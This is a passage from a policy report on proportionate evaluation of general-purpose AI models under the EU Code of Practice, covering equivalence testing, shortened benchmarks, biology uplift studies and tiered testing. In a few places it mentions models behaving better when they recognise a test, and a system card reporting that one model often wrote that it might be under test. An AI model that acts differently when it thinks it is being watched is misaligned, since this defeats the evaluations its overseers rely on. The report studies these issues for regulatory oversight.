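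Evaluators can answer some concerns about their independence. METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it used the company's models for free, and it published a less favourable conclusion than the company's own. Apollo Research excludes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the organisation under review. Anthropic says that its evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. The usual alternative is testing by the developer's own employees, who are even less independent.

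These answers deal with direct ties, but Bak-Coleman's main concern is money that arrives through a charity. Bak-Coleman does not show that this money changed any finding, and says public perception matters as well as actual influence. The objection is a reason to publish evaluators' funders and former employers, and to have a second team with different funding check the most important conclusions, but not to do without outside evaluators.

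When the Commission appoints experts under the 2026 regulation, it must consider any ownership, managers, staff or resources they share with a developer. It must also consider any contracts they have had with that developer or another one over at least the previous 12 months. Experts declare their interests, and the developer can object to them. These rules could count against the people with the most experience. Apollo says it has worked with all the leading AI companies on tests before release, so it would have contracts to declare for almost any appointment. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert, so the Commission can still appoint an experienced evaluator and explain why.

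The AI Office is also developing a system for scoring the evaluators that developers hire. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says these evaluators should have relevant expertise and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Experts from 19 organisations discussed the proposal in July 2026, and some asked for clearer criteria for financial and managerial independence.

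### When lighter access gives the same answer

How much access the AI Office needs depends on the question it wants to answer. These are examples of the lightest access that would probably be enough:

| Question | Lightest access likely to answer it |
|---|---|
| Can the model find and exploit a software flaw? | Queries to a version that does not refuse |
| Could a customer remove its safeguards by retraining it? | Retraining through an API, with the weights on the developer's servers |
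| Does it behave better when it recognises a test? | A control over the relevant internal signals, or access to internal states on the developer's machines |
| Does monitoring cover every internal use? | Records and interviews, with spot checks on the company's systems |

Secure on-site access can often replace a copy of the model or its documents. An expert who reads 100 test transcripts in a locked room at the company learns as much as one who takes them home, as long as they choose which transcripts to read. For work on the model itself, evaluators also need to run their own code and keep enough of the results for a second team to check them. On-site evaluation becomes less informative than working with a copy if company staff must approve every new experiment, because a team that would have tried 50 attacks may manage only ten.

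Having evaluators work on site lowers the risk of a leak but can take more of the developer's time, because someone has to prepare the rooms and screen and escort the visitors. For a test that needs only queries, a remote connection may be less work for the developer. Secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments that let two parties work together without revealing their data to each other, might eventually reduce both the risk of a leak and the developer's work. Charnock and colleagues say that these enclaves still require everyone to be online at once and need to become more efficient on large computations.

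Researchers could check whether a restricted set-up loses information by trying it on a model whose weights are public. One team would analyse the model directly, and another would use only the restricted set-up. If both found the same flaws, the AI Office would have good evidence that it did not need the weights for that kind of test.

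## How can a regulator tell whether a less burdensome evaluation would do as well?

A demand for a copy of a developer's documents fails the necessity step if officials could learn as much by reading them in a locked room. To apply the same step to whole evaluations, officials have to compare the ones available. This is hard because neither the burden of an evaluation nor its informational value can be reduced to a single number. For example, one test can be more realistic than another but less precise.

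### Which evaluations drop out?

Suppose officials can choose between four evaluations of a model's hacking ability. Experts have scored each from 0 to 10 for realism and for precision, meaning how little the result would change if someone repeated the evaluation. All the figures are invented.

| Evaluation | Cost | Realism | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €5,000 | 2 | 8 |
| B | €60,000 | 6 | 5 |
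| C | €80,000 | 5 | 4 |
| D | €300,000 | 9 | 9 |

B costs €20,000 less than C and scores higher on both qualities, so the AI Office has no reason to require C. Each of the other options has some advantage. A is the cheapest and is more precise than B, but it doesn't much resemble a real attack. D scores best but costs five times as much as B.

A, B and D form the Pareto frontier, the set of evaluations for which no alternative is at least as good on both burden and informational value and better on at least one. Mougan and colleagues define an evaluation on the frontier as necessary for the level of information it provides. C is not on the frontier, so it is not necessary.

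To rank A against B, officials have to decide how much realism matters compared with precision. If the two count equally, B averages 5.5 and A averages 5. B is then more informative and more expensive, so both stay on the frontier. But if realism counts for less than 43 percent of the total, A scores higher than B and is also cheaper, so B drops off the frontier. Precision may well matter more when testing whether a new model finds familiar kinds of flaw more often than its predecessor did, while realism probably matters more when testing whether criminals could use the model to break into a power company. The AI Office should set the weights before it looks at the scores, because otherwise it could choose weights that favour the test it already wanted.

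The same test can also appear on the frontier at several prices. Mougan and colleagues draw each method as a curve, because a method costs more and reveals more when testers use more tasks or give the model better tools. Suppose D uses 300 tasks, and a version with 50 tasks costs €55,000. The smaller version would be just as realistic but less precise, with a score of perhaps 6, and it would beat B in every respect. A developer that finds D too expensive could therefore propose a smaller D before looking for a different test.

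### When are two tests equally informative?

Mougan and colleagues treat two evaluations as equally effective if the difference between them is negligible for the risk, model and context in question. Two tests almost never provide exactly the same information, so requiring an exact match would let the AI Office keep a burdensome test for a trivial advantage.

Drug regulators use equivalence testing for a similar problem, deciding whether a generic medicine can replace the original. The regulator first sets a margin, which is the largest difference between the two products that would not matter. Researchers then measure the difference, and the regulator accepts the products as equivalent only if the whole range of plausible values lies inside the margin.

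Say a developer wants to replace a test of 1,000 questions with a version of 100, and the AI Office has decided that a difference of 5 points would not matter. The developer runs both versions on several models and records the difference between the two scores for each. If the differences average m, with a standard deviation of s across n models, the plausible range for the average difference is:

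m ± t × s / √n

The value of t, taken from a statistical table, is about 1.73 for 20 models and 2.13 for five. Suppose the average difference is 1 point and the standard deviation is 6.7. With 20 models, the range runs from −1.6 to 3.6 points, which is inside the margin. With five models, it widens to −5.4 to 7.4 points and extends outside the margin.

In both cases the developer could truthfully report "no significant difference" between the versions, because both ranges include zero. That result is weak evidence that the versions are equivalent, since a small enough study will hardly ever show a significant difference, however large the real one is.

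Even the result from 20 models should not satisfy the AI Office, which has to judge one model at a time. With a standard deviation of 6.7 points, the short version would miss the full score by more than 5 points for almost half of all models. It would be too high for some and too low for others, so the errors would mostly cancel out in the average. If the standard deviation were 2 points, the short version would miss by that much for only about one model in 40. The developer could achieve this without any special method, by picking 400 of the 1,000 questions at random. The standard error formula, adjusted because the short version is part of the long one, gives a standard deviation of just under 2 points for such a sample.

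The width of the margin should depend on the decision. If the AI Office would press for stronger safeguards at a score of 60 percent, an error of 5 points could change its decision about a model that scores 58, but not about one that scores 20.

### Can fewer questions give the same score?

*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 119 papers on shortening AI benchmarks. It defines the goal in nearly the same terms as the necessity step, as a test that uses fewer resources than the full one and gives a result within a set tolerance of the full result.

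Many benchmarks are repetitive. Studies from 2024 and 2025 found that on older tests such as MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics), under 20 percent of the questions gave results close to the full score. One common way to choose those questions is to look at how earlier models answered. If a group of questions always separates the same strong models from the same weak ones, one question can stand in for the group.

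Adaptive tests go further and choose each question in the light of the previous answers, as some computerised exams do for people. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) presents a system called ATLAS, which first estimates from earlier models' answers how each question behaves. The underlying formula gives the chance that a model with ability θ answers correctly:

c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

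Here b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply it separates strong from weak models, and c is the chance of guessing right. If a = 1.5 and c = 0.25, a model of ability 2 answers an easy question (b = −1) correctly 99 percent of the time and a model of ability 1 does so 96 percent of the time, so a correct answer is almost no help in telling them apart. On a harder question (b = 1.5), the rates are 76 and 49 percent, so the answer is more informative. ATLAS picks informative questions and stops when its estimate of the model's ability is precise enough. It needed up to 90 percent fewer questions than the full benchmarks.

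That figure is a maximum, from a field where benchmarks can have tens of thousands of questions. Ling and colleagues conclude that no compression ratio is safe for all benchmarks. A subset of questions that preserves the overall ranking of models may still reverse two models with similar scores. Patterns in earlier models' answers may not hold for a new model, and after a large jump in ability, carefully chosen questions may do little better than random ones. This is awkward for a regulator, because the models that most need scrutiny tend to be those that differ most from their predecessors.

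Collecting the earlier answers costs money too. In the hacking evaluation priced earlier, one attempt at a task cost $10. Running 30 older models once on all 78 tasks would cost $23,400, as much as all the attempts in that evaluation. The investment pays off only if many later models take the shortened test. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) adds that new tests and safety-critical ones may have no calibrated questions to draw on.

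Adaptive testing can also replace one burden with another. Testers can finish 20 ten-hour agent tasks in ten hours by running them side by side, but if each result determines the next task, the tasks take more than eight days. A delayed release may cost the developer more than adaptive testing saves on computing. Different models also get different questions, so a second team can repeat the test only if the first kept a complete log of which questions it asked and why.

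A simpler way to reduce the burden is to keep the same test but stop once the answer is clear. Suppose the AI Office wants stronger safeguards for any model that solves at least 30 of 100 hacking tasks. If a model solves 30 of the first 35, the developer can stop, because the other 65 can't change the AI Office's decision. *Knowing When to Stop* proposes a statistical version, in which software checks during the run whether the results so far are enough for a reliable conclusion. The developer and the AI Office should agree on the stopping rule beforehand, because a developer that checks the score after every task and stops when it likes the result will report scores that are too low.

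Shortening a test is different from repairing it. When Epoch AI removed faulty problems from FrontierMath, it wanted the scores to change, because the old ones were partly wrong. Ling and colleagues say that a repaired benchmark needs to be checked as a new test. A developer that drops 200 questions as "flawed" therefore has to show that they were flawed, and can't defend the shorter version by showing that its scores match the old ones.

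### Can a cheap test predict an expensive one?

Unlike a shortened test, a substitute measures something different from the full test, so the regulator has to know whether the substitute's results predict the full test's. The best evidence comes from biology, where question sets are cheap to run and laboratory studies are slow and expensive.

AI models overtook specialists on question sets in 2025. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a post on METR's website (2026). The models also helped beginners. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments computer-based problems from eight sets of biology tasks. Some worked with several leading models and some with only the internet. AI raised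 accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. On a virology test, novices with AI scored 28 percent, novices without it 5 percent, and experts without it 22 percent. On most of the question sets, the best model alone scored higher than novices using AI, which suggests that the novices did not get the most out of the models.

If these question sets were a good substitute for laboratory work, AI should have helped novices in the laboratory about as much as it did on the questions. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the largest study of its kind. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The participants had eight weeks in a real laboratory,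 without an instructor, to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. Together, these tasks stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the study, but the funders had no authority over its design.

| | On a computer (Zhang and colleagues) | In a laboratory (Hong and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 novices | 153 novices |
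| Time | Up to 13 hours on the longest tasks | 39 sessions of four hours |
| Measure of success | Correct answers | Completing all three core tasks |
| Without AI | About 5 percent | 6.6 percent (5 of 76) |
| With AI | Over 17 percent | 5.2 percent (4 of 77) |

The laboratory result leaves open whether AI made a difference, because so few people succeeded in either group. The data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter of what it was without AI, multiplying it by 2.6, or anything in between. In percentage points, the plausible range runs from a fall of about 8 to a rise of about 5. If a regulator had decided beforehand that it could ignore a rise of at most 3 points, the study would have failed the equivalence test, because the range includes larger rises. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. With the rates they saw, they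 had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Some results suggested that AI helped. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. AI users were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

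Still, a rise as steep as the one on the computer tasks, from 5 to over 17 percent, fits the laboratory data poorly. Part of the gap may exist because the two studies had different participants and tasks. But anyone who had used the question sets to predict the laboratory result would have overestimated how much AI helped.

Many experts overestimated the result of the laboratory study. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast it, including virologists, biosecurity experts and people with strong forecasting records. The median forecast was that 27 percent would succeed with AI and 12 percent without. The virologists were furthest off, at 40 and 30 percent. After learning the result, 65 people answered a second survey, which asked again about the chance of a large outbreak caused by people in 2028.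 Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The laboratory study therefore gave forecasters information that the question sets had not, which is good evidence that the two are not equally informative.

### Why did the question sets mislead?

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill, which a written question cannot test. Both groups in the laboratory study rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice, which a better computer test could have revealed.

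Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found support for the second explanation in participants' notebooks and chat records. To assemble the DNA, participants first had to pick the right pieces from a list, which takes no laboratory skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but many had also requested wrong ones, and some used them. Only 29 used the right pieces and method in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore 41 percent, compared with 21 percent if all 56 are counted.

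Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, so a regulator shouldn't use the 2025 laboratory result to clear a 2026 model. Their analysis suggests that a better substitute could be a test of whether a model picks the right DNA pieces for a beginner who asks a vague question. Participants failed at that step, and a virology quiz written in expert language mostly doesn't cover it.

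More realistic computer tests have begun to appear. *LABBench2* (2026) reworked an earlier set of biology questions so that models had to write their own answers and find information in files or papers. Accuracy fell by 26 to 46 percent, depending on the model, so the older format had overstated how well the models would do in more realistic work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests models on biology tasks that also require software. Leading models match or exceed experts on it, and one model wrote and ran a procedure that made a laboratory robot assemble DNA. If robots do more of the manual work, beginners' lack of hands-on skill will protect the public less, and computer tests may become better predictors of what beginners can do with a model's help.

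Another possible substitute is a small human study without laboratory work. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one that the company ran before releasing its AI model Beam. Novices used either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3, to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, and the testers checked each plan for 14 features needed for it to work in a laboratory. Without one participant, the Kimi group's combined score would have dropped from about 66 to 10. A comparison that depends so heavily on one person can't show whether Beam helps more than Kimi K3 does. Reflection acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant and does not show whether any plan would work in practice.

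### What would it take to validate a substitute?

Researchers need results from both tests, for several models of different ability, to show that a less burdensome test predicts the results of a more burdensome one. The laboratory study pooled many models from a few months of 2025, so it provides close to a single data point. That is enough to show that a prediction failed, but not to work out a better one.

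More data points would be expensive. In the METR post, a researcher who helped run the laboratory study puts its cost at $1.9 million and says that four people worked on it for more than a year. The earlier estimate of $400,000 for a study with 400 novices covered only their pay, so the full cost is evidently several times higher. The researcher argues that building a major question set costs a comparable amount, an estimated $0.4 million for the virology test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. But developers can run a finished question set on every new model, while a laboratory study needs new participants each time. Comparing five models with each other and with the internet alone, at 75 people per group, would take 450 novices, and even that might be too few if success rates were as low as in 2025.

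The METR post proposes that developers run question sets on every model, and that a laboratory study check about twice a year whether the question sets still predict what beginners can do. Developers would not each need their own study, and several could share the cost of one. This arrangement works only if developers can still tighten safeguards after release, which is impossible once anyone can download the model. It also assumes that a few months of higher risk are tolerable. Four new leading models came out while the 2025 study was running.

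Until such studies exist, the AI Office will have to judge many substitutes by argument. It can check which step in the path to harm the substitute covers, whether people fail at that step in practice, and whether the test is more likely to overstate or understate the danger. A substitute may be reliable in only one direction. When models still scored well below experts on biology questions, a low score helped to rule out danger, because a model that gets the theory wrong is unlikely to guide a beginner through the practical work. Leading models now outscore the experts, so the same questions can no longer rule out danger from them, although they may still be enough for a much weaker model.

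### How much does the necessity step decide?

The comparison removes wasteful tests, but it does not determine how much testing is enough. In the example with four evaluations, A at €5,000 and D at €300,000 both pass because neither has a cheaper alternative that does as well.

The more qualities officials consider, the fewer evaluations they can rule out. If ten evaluations had scores completely unrelated to one another, on average about three would be on the frontier with two criteria and about nine with six. Mougan and colleagues name six criteria, four for informational value and two for burden. In practice, better tests tend to be more burdensome, which keeps even more of them on the frontier. When Mougan and colleagues compared three methods of testing hacking ability, they could not rule out any of them.

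The AI Office can make the step stricter by setting a minimum for each quality before it compares tests. If it needs a realism score of at least 5 and a precision score of at least 4, then A is unsuitable, and B is the cheapest of the rest. D would then be unnecessary, because B meets the stated aim at a fifth of the price. A developer could also challenge a specific choice, that of 5 and not 2 as the minimum for realism. But comparing the tests cannot justify those minimums.

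A generous margin for "negligible" differences can cause the opposite problem. If one point of realism counts as negligible, a developer could replace D with a test that scores 8, and later replace that test with one that scores 7. After four such changes the score would be 5, although nobody accepted a loss of four points. To prevent this, the AI Office should compare every proposed substitute with the level of information it originally required, not with the last test it accepted.

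The frontier also includes only the tests that officials know about. Developers often have less burdensome internal tests that they haven't disclosed. A developer that wants the AI Office to accept one has to disclose it, along with results from enough models to show how it compares. Mougan and colleagues ask researchers to compare new evaluations with existing ones. Without such comparisons, an evaluation can look necessary only because nobody has measured the alternatives.

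## When is light testing enough, and what should trigger heavier testing?

A regulator that can't rule out either a €5,000 test or a €300,000 one can use the cheap test first and require the expensive one only for models that do well on the cheap one. Mougan and colleagues recommend this tiered approach.

Light testing works because failure on an easy task is more informative than success. Someone who can't swim one length of a pool won't swim the English Channel, but most people who can swim a length couldn't swim the Channel either. Likewise, a model that can't exploit a software flaw after testers have pointed it out is very unlikely to break into a real company's network.

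The failure has to be clear, though. It takes 59 straight failures to show with 95 percent confidence that a model solves fewer than 5 percent of such tasks. The task also has to require a skill that is essential to the attack, and the testers have to bring out the model's full ability.

Mougan and colleagues would move to heavier tests when the light ones are inconclusive, saturated or suggestive of higher risk. These might use more realistic tasks, longer running times or extra tools. They would keep testing until evaluators are confident enough in their risk estimate, an approach they link to the precautionary principle. They don't say how much confidence is enough, but a regulator can stop testing once no plausible result would change its decision.

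### Light tests under the Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code tells developers to run "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout a model's life. These can be automated, and they don't have to meet the Code's standards for rigour, elicitation and staffing. Each developer chooses the trigger points and justifies them in its safety framework, the document that describes how it manages systemic risk. A trigger point can depend on time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute, or what the model can reach and operate. If the results are worrying, the developer must broaden or deepen its assessment, or start a full one.

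Even when a light test finds nothing concerning, the Code still requires developers to complete the full assessment before release. This is stricter than the scheme Mougan and colleagues describe, in which a model's clear failure on easy tasks can be enough to rule out elevated risk. The Code leaves some room for light methods within the full assessment. Its preamble says that developers will often need state-of-the-art methods "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" with a less advanced one. The Code also requires evaluation methods to be "appropriate", which its glossary defines as suitable and necessary for the purpose. This definition covers the first two steps of the proportionality test but not the third.

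After release, the developer has to repeat the full process when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. The European Commission's text gives these examples:

- a condition that the developer itself named as one that would undermine its case has occurred;
- the model's capabilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power at the time of use;
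- people use the model, or build it into products, in materially different ways;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one;
- new developments show that the earlier tests were a poor guide to the real world, or testing methods have materially improved.

When a developer's deliberate change triggers a new assessment, the developer must finish the assessment before releasing the change. In other cases it has a "reasonable" time to finish. Developers also send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip the update if the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

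In a full assessment, developers need not repeat the parts of an earlier assessment of the model that are "still appropriate". For example, if a developer gives its model a web browser, its old evidence on hacking may no longer hold, because the model can now look up known security flaws. But a test of whether the model can recall the steps of a laboratory procedure unaided would still be valid.

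### Models that resemble one already assessed

The Code offers further relief for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The comparison applies to one systemic risk at a time, so a model can qualify for biological weapons and not for hacking. A model can serve as the reference if it meets three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or it has completed the full assessment with a finding of acceptable risk, and the AI Office has received the report.
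- The developer making the comparison knows enough about the reference model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models, and for others if the developer has everything it would need to assess them fully, including the weights.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three conditions of its own:

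- The developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the harm could occur.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on all relevant light benchmarks of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk. These benchmarks must be at least state of the art. The developer may disregard a minor gain that does not materially increase the risk.
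- No known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

The developer must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and anything it doesn't know about the reference model. If that model later stops qualifying as a reference, the developer has six months to find another or complete everything it skipped.

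For a model that qualifies, the developer doesn't have to commission independent evaluators for that risk, give outside researchers free access after release, or publish a summary of its report. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly update. The listed exemptions don't include the developer's own evaluations. However, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, allows lighter evaluations that only confirm the model remains within known limits. The Code does mention "reduced" parts of the assessment, so this reading is possible, but a developer would be wise to check it with the AI Office first.

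Saturation can make the benchmark condition too easy to meet. Two models can both score 98 percent on a virology quiz even if one is a far better guide to laboratory work. The AI Office could object that a quiz is no longer state of the art if every leading model scores 98 percent on it.

Small gains can also add up from one model to the next, just as small losses can add up when a developer repeatedly replaces one test with another. A model that qualifies can apparently become the reference for the next one if its developer completed the remaining assessment and submitted the report. After several models, outside evaluators may have examined only the first. The AI Office could prevent this by asking developers to compare each new model with the last one that outside evaluators tested.

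Lower ability doesn't guarantee better behaviour either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes reduced testing under the company's own policy. Because the model "does not push the capability frontier", Anthropic ran five automated biological evaluations and no expert red-teaming or uplift trials. It tested several versions, including one without safeguards, and reported the highest score for each evaluation. Capability was a reasonable basis for testing biology lightly. But Sonnet 5 did less well than Anthropic's more capable recent models on the company's measures of alignment (how closely a model follows its intended values). It also wrote much more often than earlier models that it might be in a test. Comparing capability scores would have missed both facts, which matter for loss of control. Anthropic did assess the model's behaviour separately, with automated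 audits and a review of training data.

### A screen for deciding which models need scrutiny

Vanschoren proposed a two-tier scheme in 2025, when the Code was still in draft, to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risk. The Code's rules, by contrast, apply to models already in that class.

Under this scheme, every general-purpose model would first undergo cheap benchmarks of general ability and quick tests for manipulation and loss of control, which might use simulated conversations with users. A model that scored below a threshold and raised no red flags would generally need no further safety testing. Models above the threshold would go on to tests for particular dangers, such as hacking or biological weapons. So would models intended for high-risk fields such as medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure, whatever their scores. A group of experts from several disciplines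 would set the threshold.

A developer whose model scores low could therefore skip the heavier tests altogether, which the Code does not allow before release. That is easier to defend for the models Vanschoren had in mind, most of which are far from the most advanced. The scheme is weakest for models with mediocre general ability and one dangerous speciality. Vanschoren warns that such models exist, but the first tier directly tests only for manipulation and loss of control. A model trained heavily on virology could pass it unless someone classed virology as a high-risk field. Adding a short biology test and a short hacking test to the first tier would close most of this gap with little extra testing.

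### What tiered testing saves and what it misses

The savings depend on how many models the light test flags. Suppose the useful test from the earlier example, which flags 90 percent of dangerous models and 20 percent of harmless ones, costs €10,000. A heavy test costs €500,000 and, for simplicity, never makes a mistake. One model in ten is dangerous.

The light test flags 270 of every 1,000 models, 90 of them dangerous, and only these 270 take the heavy test. The average cost per model is €10,000 plus 27 percent of €500,000, or €145,000, compared with €500,000 if every model took the heavy test. But the light test misses ten dangerous models in every 1,000.

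In general, if L and H are the costs of the light and heavy tests, P is the share of dangerous models, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then:

average cost = L + H × [P × d + (1 − P) × f]

share of models that are dangerous and missed = P × (1 − d)

Suppose weak elicitation cuts the detection rate to 60 percent. The light test then flags only 240 of every 1,000 models, so the average cost falls to €130,000, but the number of dangerous models it misses rises to 40. The worse test looks cheaper because each dangerous model it misses avoids the cost of a heavy test. Weak elicitation would probably reduce false alarms too. If the false alarm rate fell from 20 to 13 percent, the average cost would drop to €98,500.

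A developer that runs its own light tests therefore saves money by running them badly, even if it doesn't intend to. A team with a deadline has little reason to look for better prompts when the results are already reassuring.

The table compares several designs, using invented rates throughout.

| Design | Average cost per model | Dangerous models missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy test for every model | €500,000 | 0 |
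| Light test, then heavy | €145,000 | 10 |
| The same with weak elicitation | €130,000 | 40 |
| The same with a lower threshold (97% detection, 35% false alarms) | €216,000 | 3 |
| Saturated light test (98% detection, 95% false alarms), then heavy | €486,500 | 2 |
| Light, medium, then heavy | About €75,000 | 14 or 15 |

The medium test in the last row costs €50,000, detects 95 percent of the dangerous models that reach it and flags 10 percent of the harmless ones. Two-thirds of the models that the light test flags are harmless, so clearing most of them before the heavy test saves a great deal of money. But each extra stage is another chance to miss a dangerous model. An imperfect heavy test would also add to the misses. If it caught only 90 percent of the dangerous models that reached it, the basic two-stage design would miss nine more per 1,000 models tested.

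### How to design the first test

A low bill can mean the test is bad, so the AI Office should never approve a light test on its savings alone, and needs evidence of the test's detection rate. The Office can't get this evidence from the models the test flags, because any models it missed are among those it cleared.

One way to check the light test is to run it on models that heavier tests have already shown to be dangerous. Trying it on ten such models would cost €100,000. If it flagged nine, its true detection rate would probably be between 55 and nearly 100 percent. That range is wide, but ten models would be enough to expose a very bad test. Models that are only just dangerous are the most useful for this, since almost any test will catch the strongest ones.

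The AI Office could also give the heavy test to a random sample of cleared models. This would work well in a market with thousands of models, but the AI Office may see only about 30 a year, if 15 developers each release two. The light test in the example would clear about 22 of them. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of cleared models are dangerous, officials would need to give the heavy test to 59 and find no dangerous ones. Even if they tested every cleared model, that would take almost three years and cost €29.5 million. A small sample can't measure the miss rate, but it gives developers a reason to run the light test properly, because a heavy test might expose careless testing. A developer could object that nothing about its model justified a heavy test. The AI Office would have a better answer if developers had agreed to random checks beforehand as a condition of lighter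 testing.

The threshold for moving to a heavier test should be low. In the table, lowering it adds €71,000 to the cost of testing each model and catches seven more dangerous models per 1,000 tested, at about €10 million each. Whether that is worth paying depends on how much harm such a model would do.

The threshold also has to allow for progress between tests. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can solve 60 percent of a set of hacking tasks, and its score could rise by up to 15 points before the next test. With 100 tasks, the score could also be about 10 points too low by chance. The threshold should then be 60 − 15 − 10, or 35 percent. The Code requires a margin of this kind when developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, and the margin must account for later gains in capability and for weak elicitation.

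Developers should drop a light test once it is saturated, because in the table it then saves under 3 percent of the cost of giving every model the heavy test. In practice, the bigger danger is that they replace it with softer evidence instead of a harder test. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes how Anthropic judged whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. Most of the company's autonomy tests were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Such a survey can add useful evidence, but the respondents were judging their own employer's model. Under tiered testing, Anthropic should have responded to the saturation with harder tasks.

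### Which triggers work

Some triggers give early warning and others give strong evidence, and few do both.

| Trigger | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer knows it in advance | Overlooks gains made after training |
| Capability score | Measures ability directly | Chance variation and saturation |
| New tools or more computing time | Catches a rise in danger without new training | Customers can add tools themselves |
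| Wider access | Comes before more people can misuse the model | Unrelated to the model's ability |
| Incident or near miss | Comes from real use | May come after the harm |
| Fixed date | Hard to overlook | Takes no account of the pace of progress |

METR's template suggests a light test during training each time "effective compute" doubles. This measure counts improvements in training methods as extra computation. A model that goes from 10^25 to 10^26 operations passes three doublings, so at €10,000 each the tests would cost €30,000. That is a small price for finding out during training, and not only before release, that a model needs heavier tests or better protection against theft.

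A trigger based on scores needs enough tasks to be reliable. For example, a rule might require the heavy test for any model that scores at least 5 percentage points above its predecessor. If each model gets 100 freshly chosen tasks and solves about half, the rule will require the heavy test for about a quarter of models that are no better than their predecessors. With 400 tasks, that falls to 8 percent.

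New tools should be a separate trigger for testing because they can suddenly make an existing model more dangerous. Extra computing time can have the same effect, as AISI's hacking tests showed. But a full assessment for every new tool would be excessive, and the Code requires one only for a material change. A developer could check whether a change is material by running the light test with and without the tool. If the tool makes no difference on tasks where it ought to help, the earlier assessment probably still holds. METR's template also calls for light tests before a developer gives new teams access to a model or uses it to run significant internal operations.

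Incidents are the most convincing trigger for heavier testing, but they come later than any other. The Code reduces the delay by including near misses and events involving similar models, so a competitor's accident can require a developer to reassess its own model. Incident triggers work for dangers that start small, but they offer little protection against a single catastrophic attack, or once anyone can download the model.

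Testing at fixed intervals covers whatever the other triggers miss, but it gives less protection when progress is faster. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, the Code's six-month interval spans as much progress as a year used to. Triggers based on effective compute or capability scores adjust automatically to the pace of progress.

### When to skip a tier

When progress is fast, a light test can be a poor place to start. Suppose a developer expects its new model to be far better than any before it, and the chance that the model is dangerous is 60 percent instead of 10. A clean result on the light test from the example would still leave a 16 percent chance of danger, which is too high for most regulators to accept. Since the heavy test would follow either result, the developer should start with it and save the time the light test would add before release.

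If a model has a 1 percent chance of being dangerous, a clean light test lowers that chance to about 0.1 percent. A flag raises it to only about 4 percent, so a medium test makes more sense as the next step than the €500,000 one.

Developers can also skip the heavy test by treating a model as dangerous without proof. According to METR's template, the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think did this for biological risk in 2025. Under the template, any model with similar scores on biology benchmarks is presumed to have reached the same level, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory study, shows otherwise. Anthropic still treats its models as dangerous without proof for basic help with known weapons. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, the company's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, some of which involved people, therefore focused on whether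 the model could replace or greatly speed up expert researchers.

This frees scarce specialists to work on the question that is still open, but it also puts unnecessary safeguards on some harmless models. In the worked example, two-thirds of flagged models are harmless, and their filters would sometimes block requests from legitimate biologists.

The developer still has to do some heavy testing. Under the Code, the more its case for release depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard. In METR's template, for example, developers verify that red-teamers can't find a general way around the protections against biological misuse in thousands of hours of trying. At $150 an hour, 2,000 hours would cost $300,000. If the developer later wants to relax those protections, it will also need the evidence about the model's ability that it chose not to collect.

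## How should the value of an evaluation be weighed against its burden?

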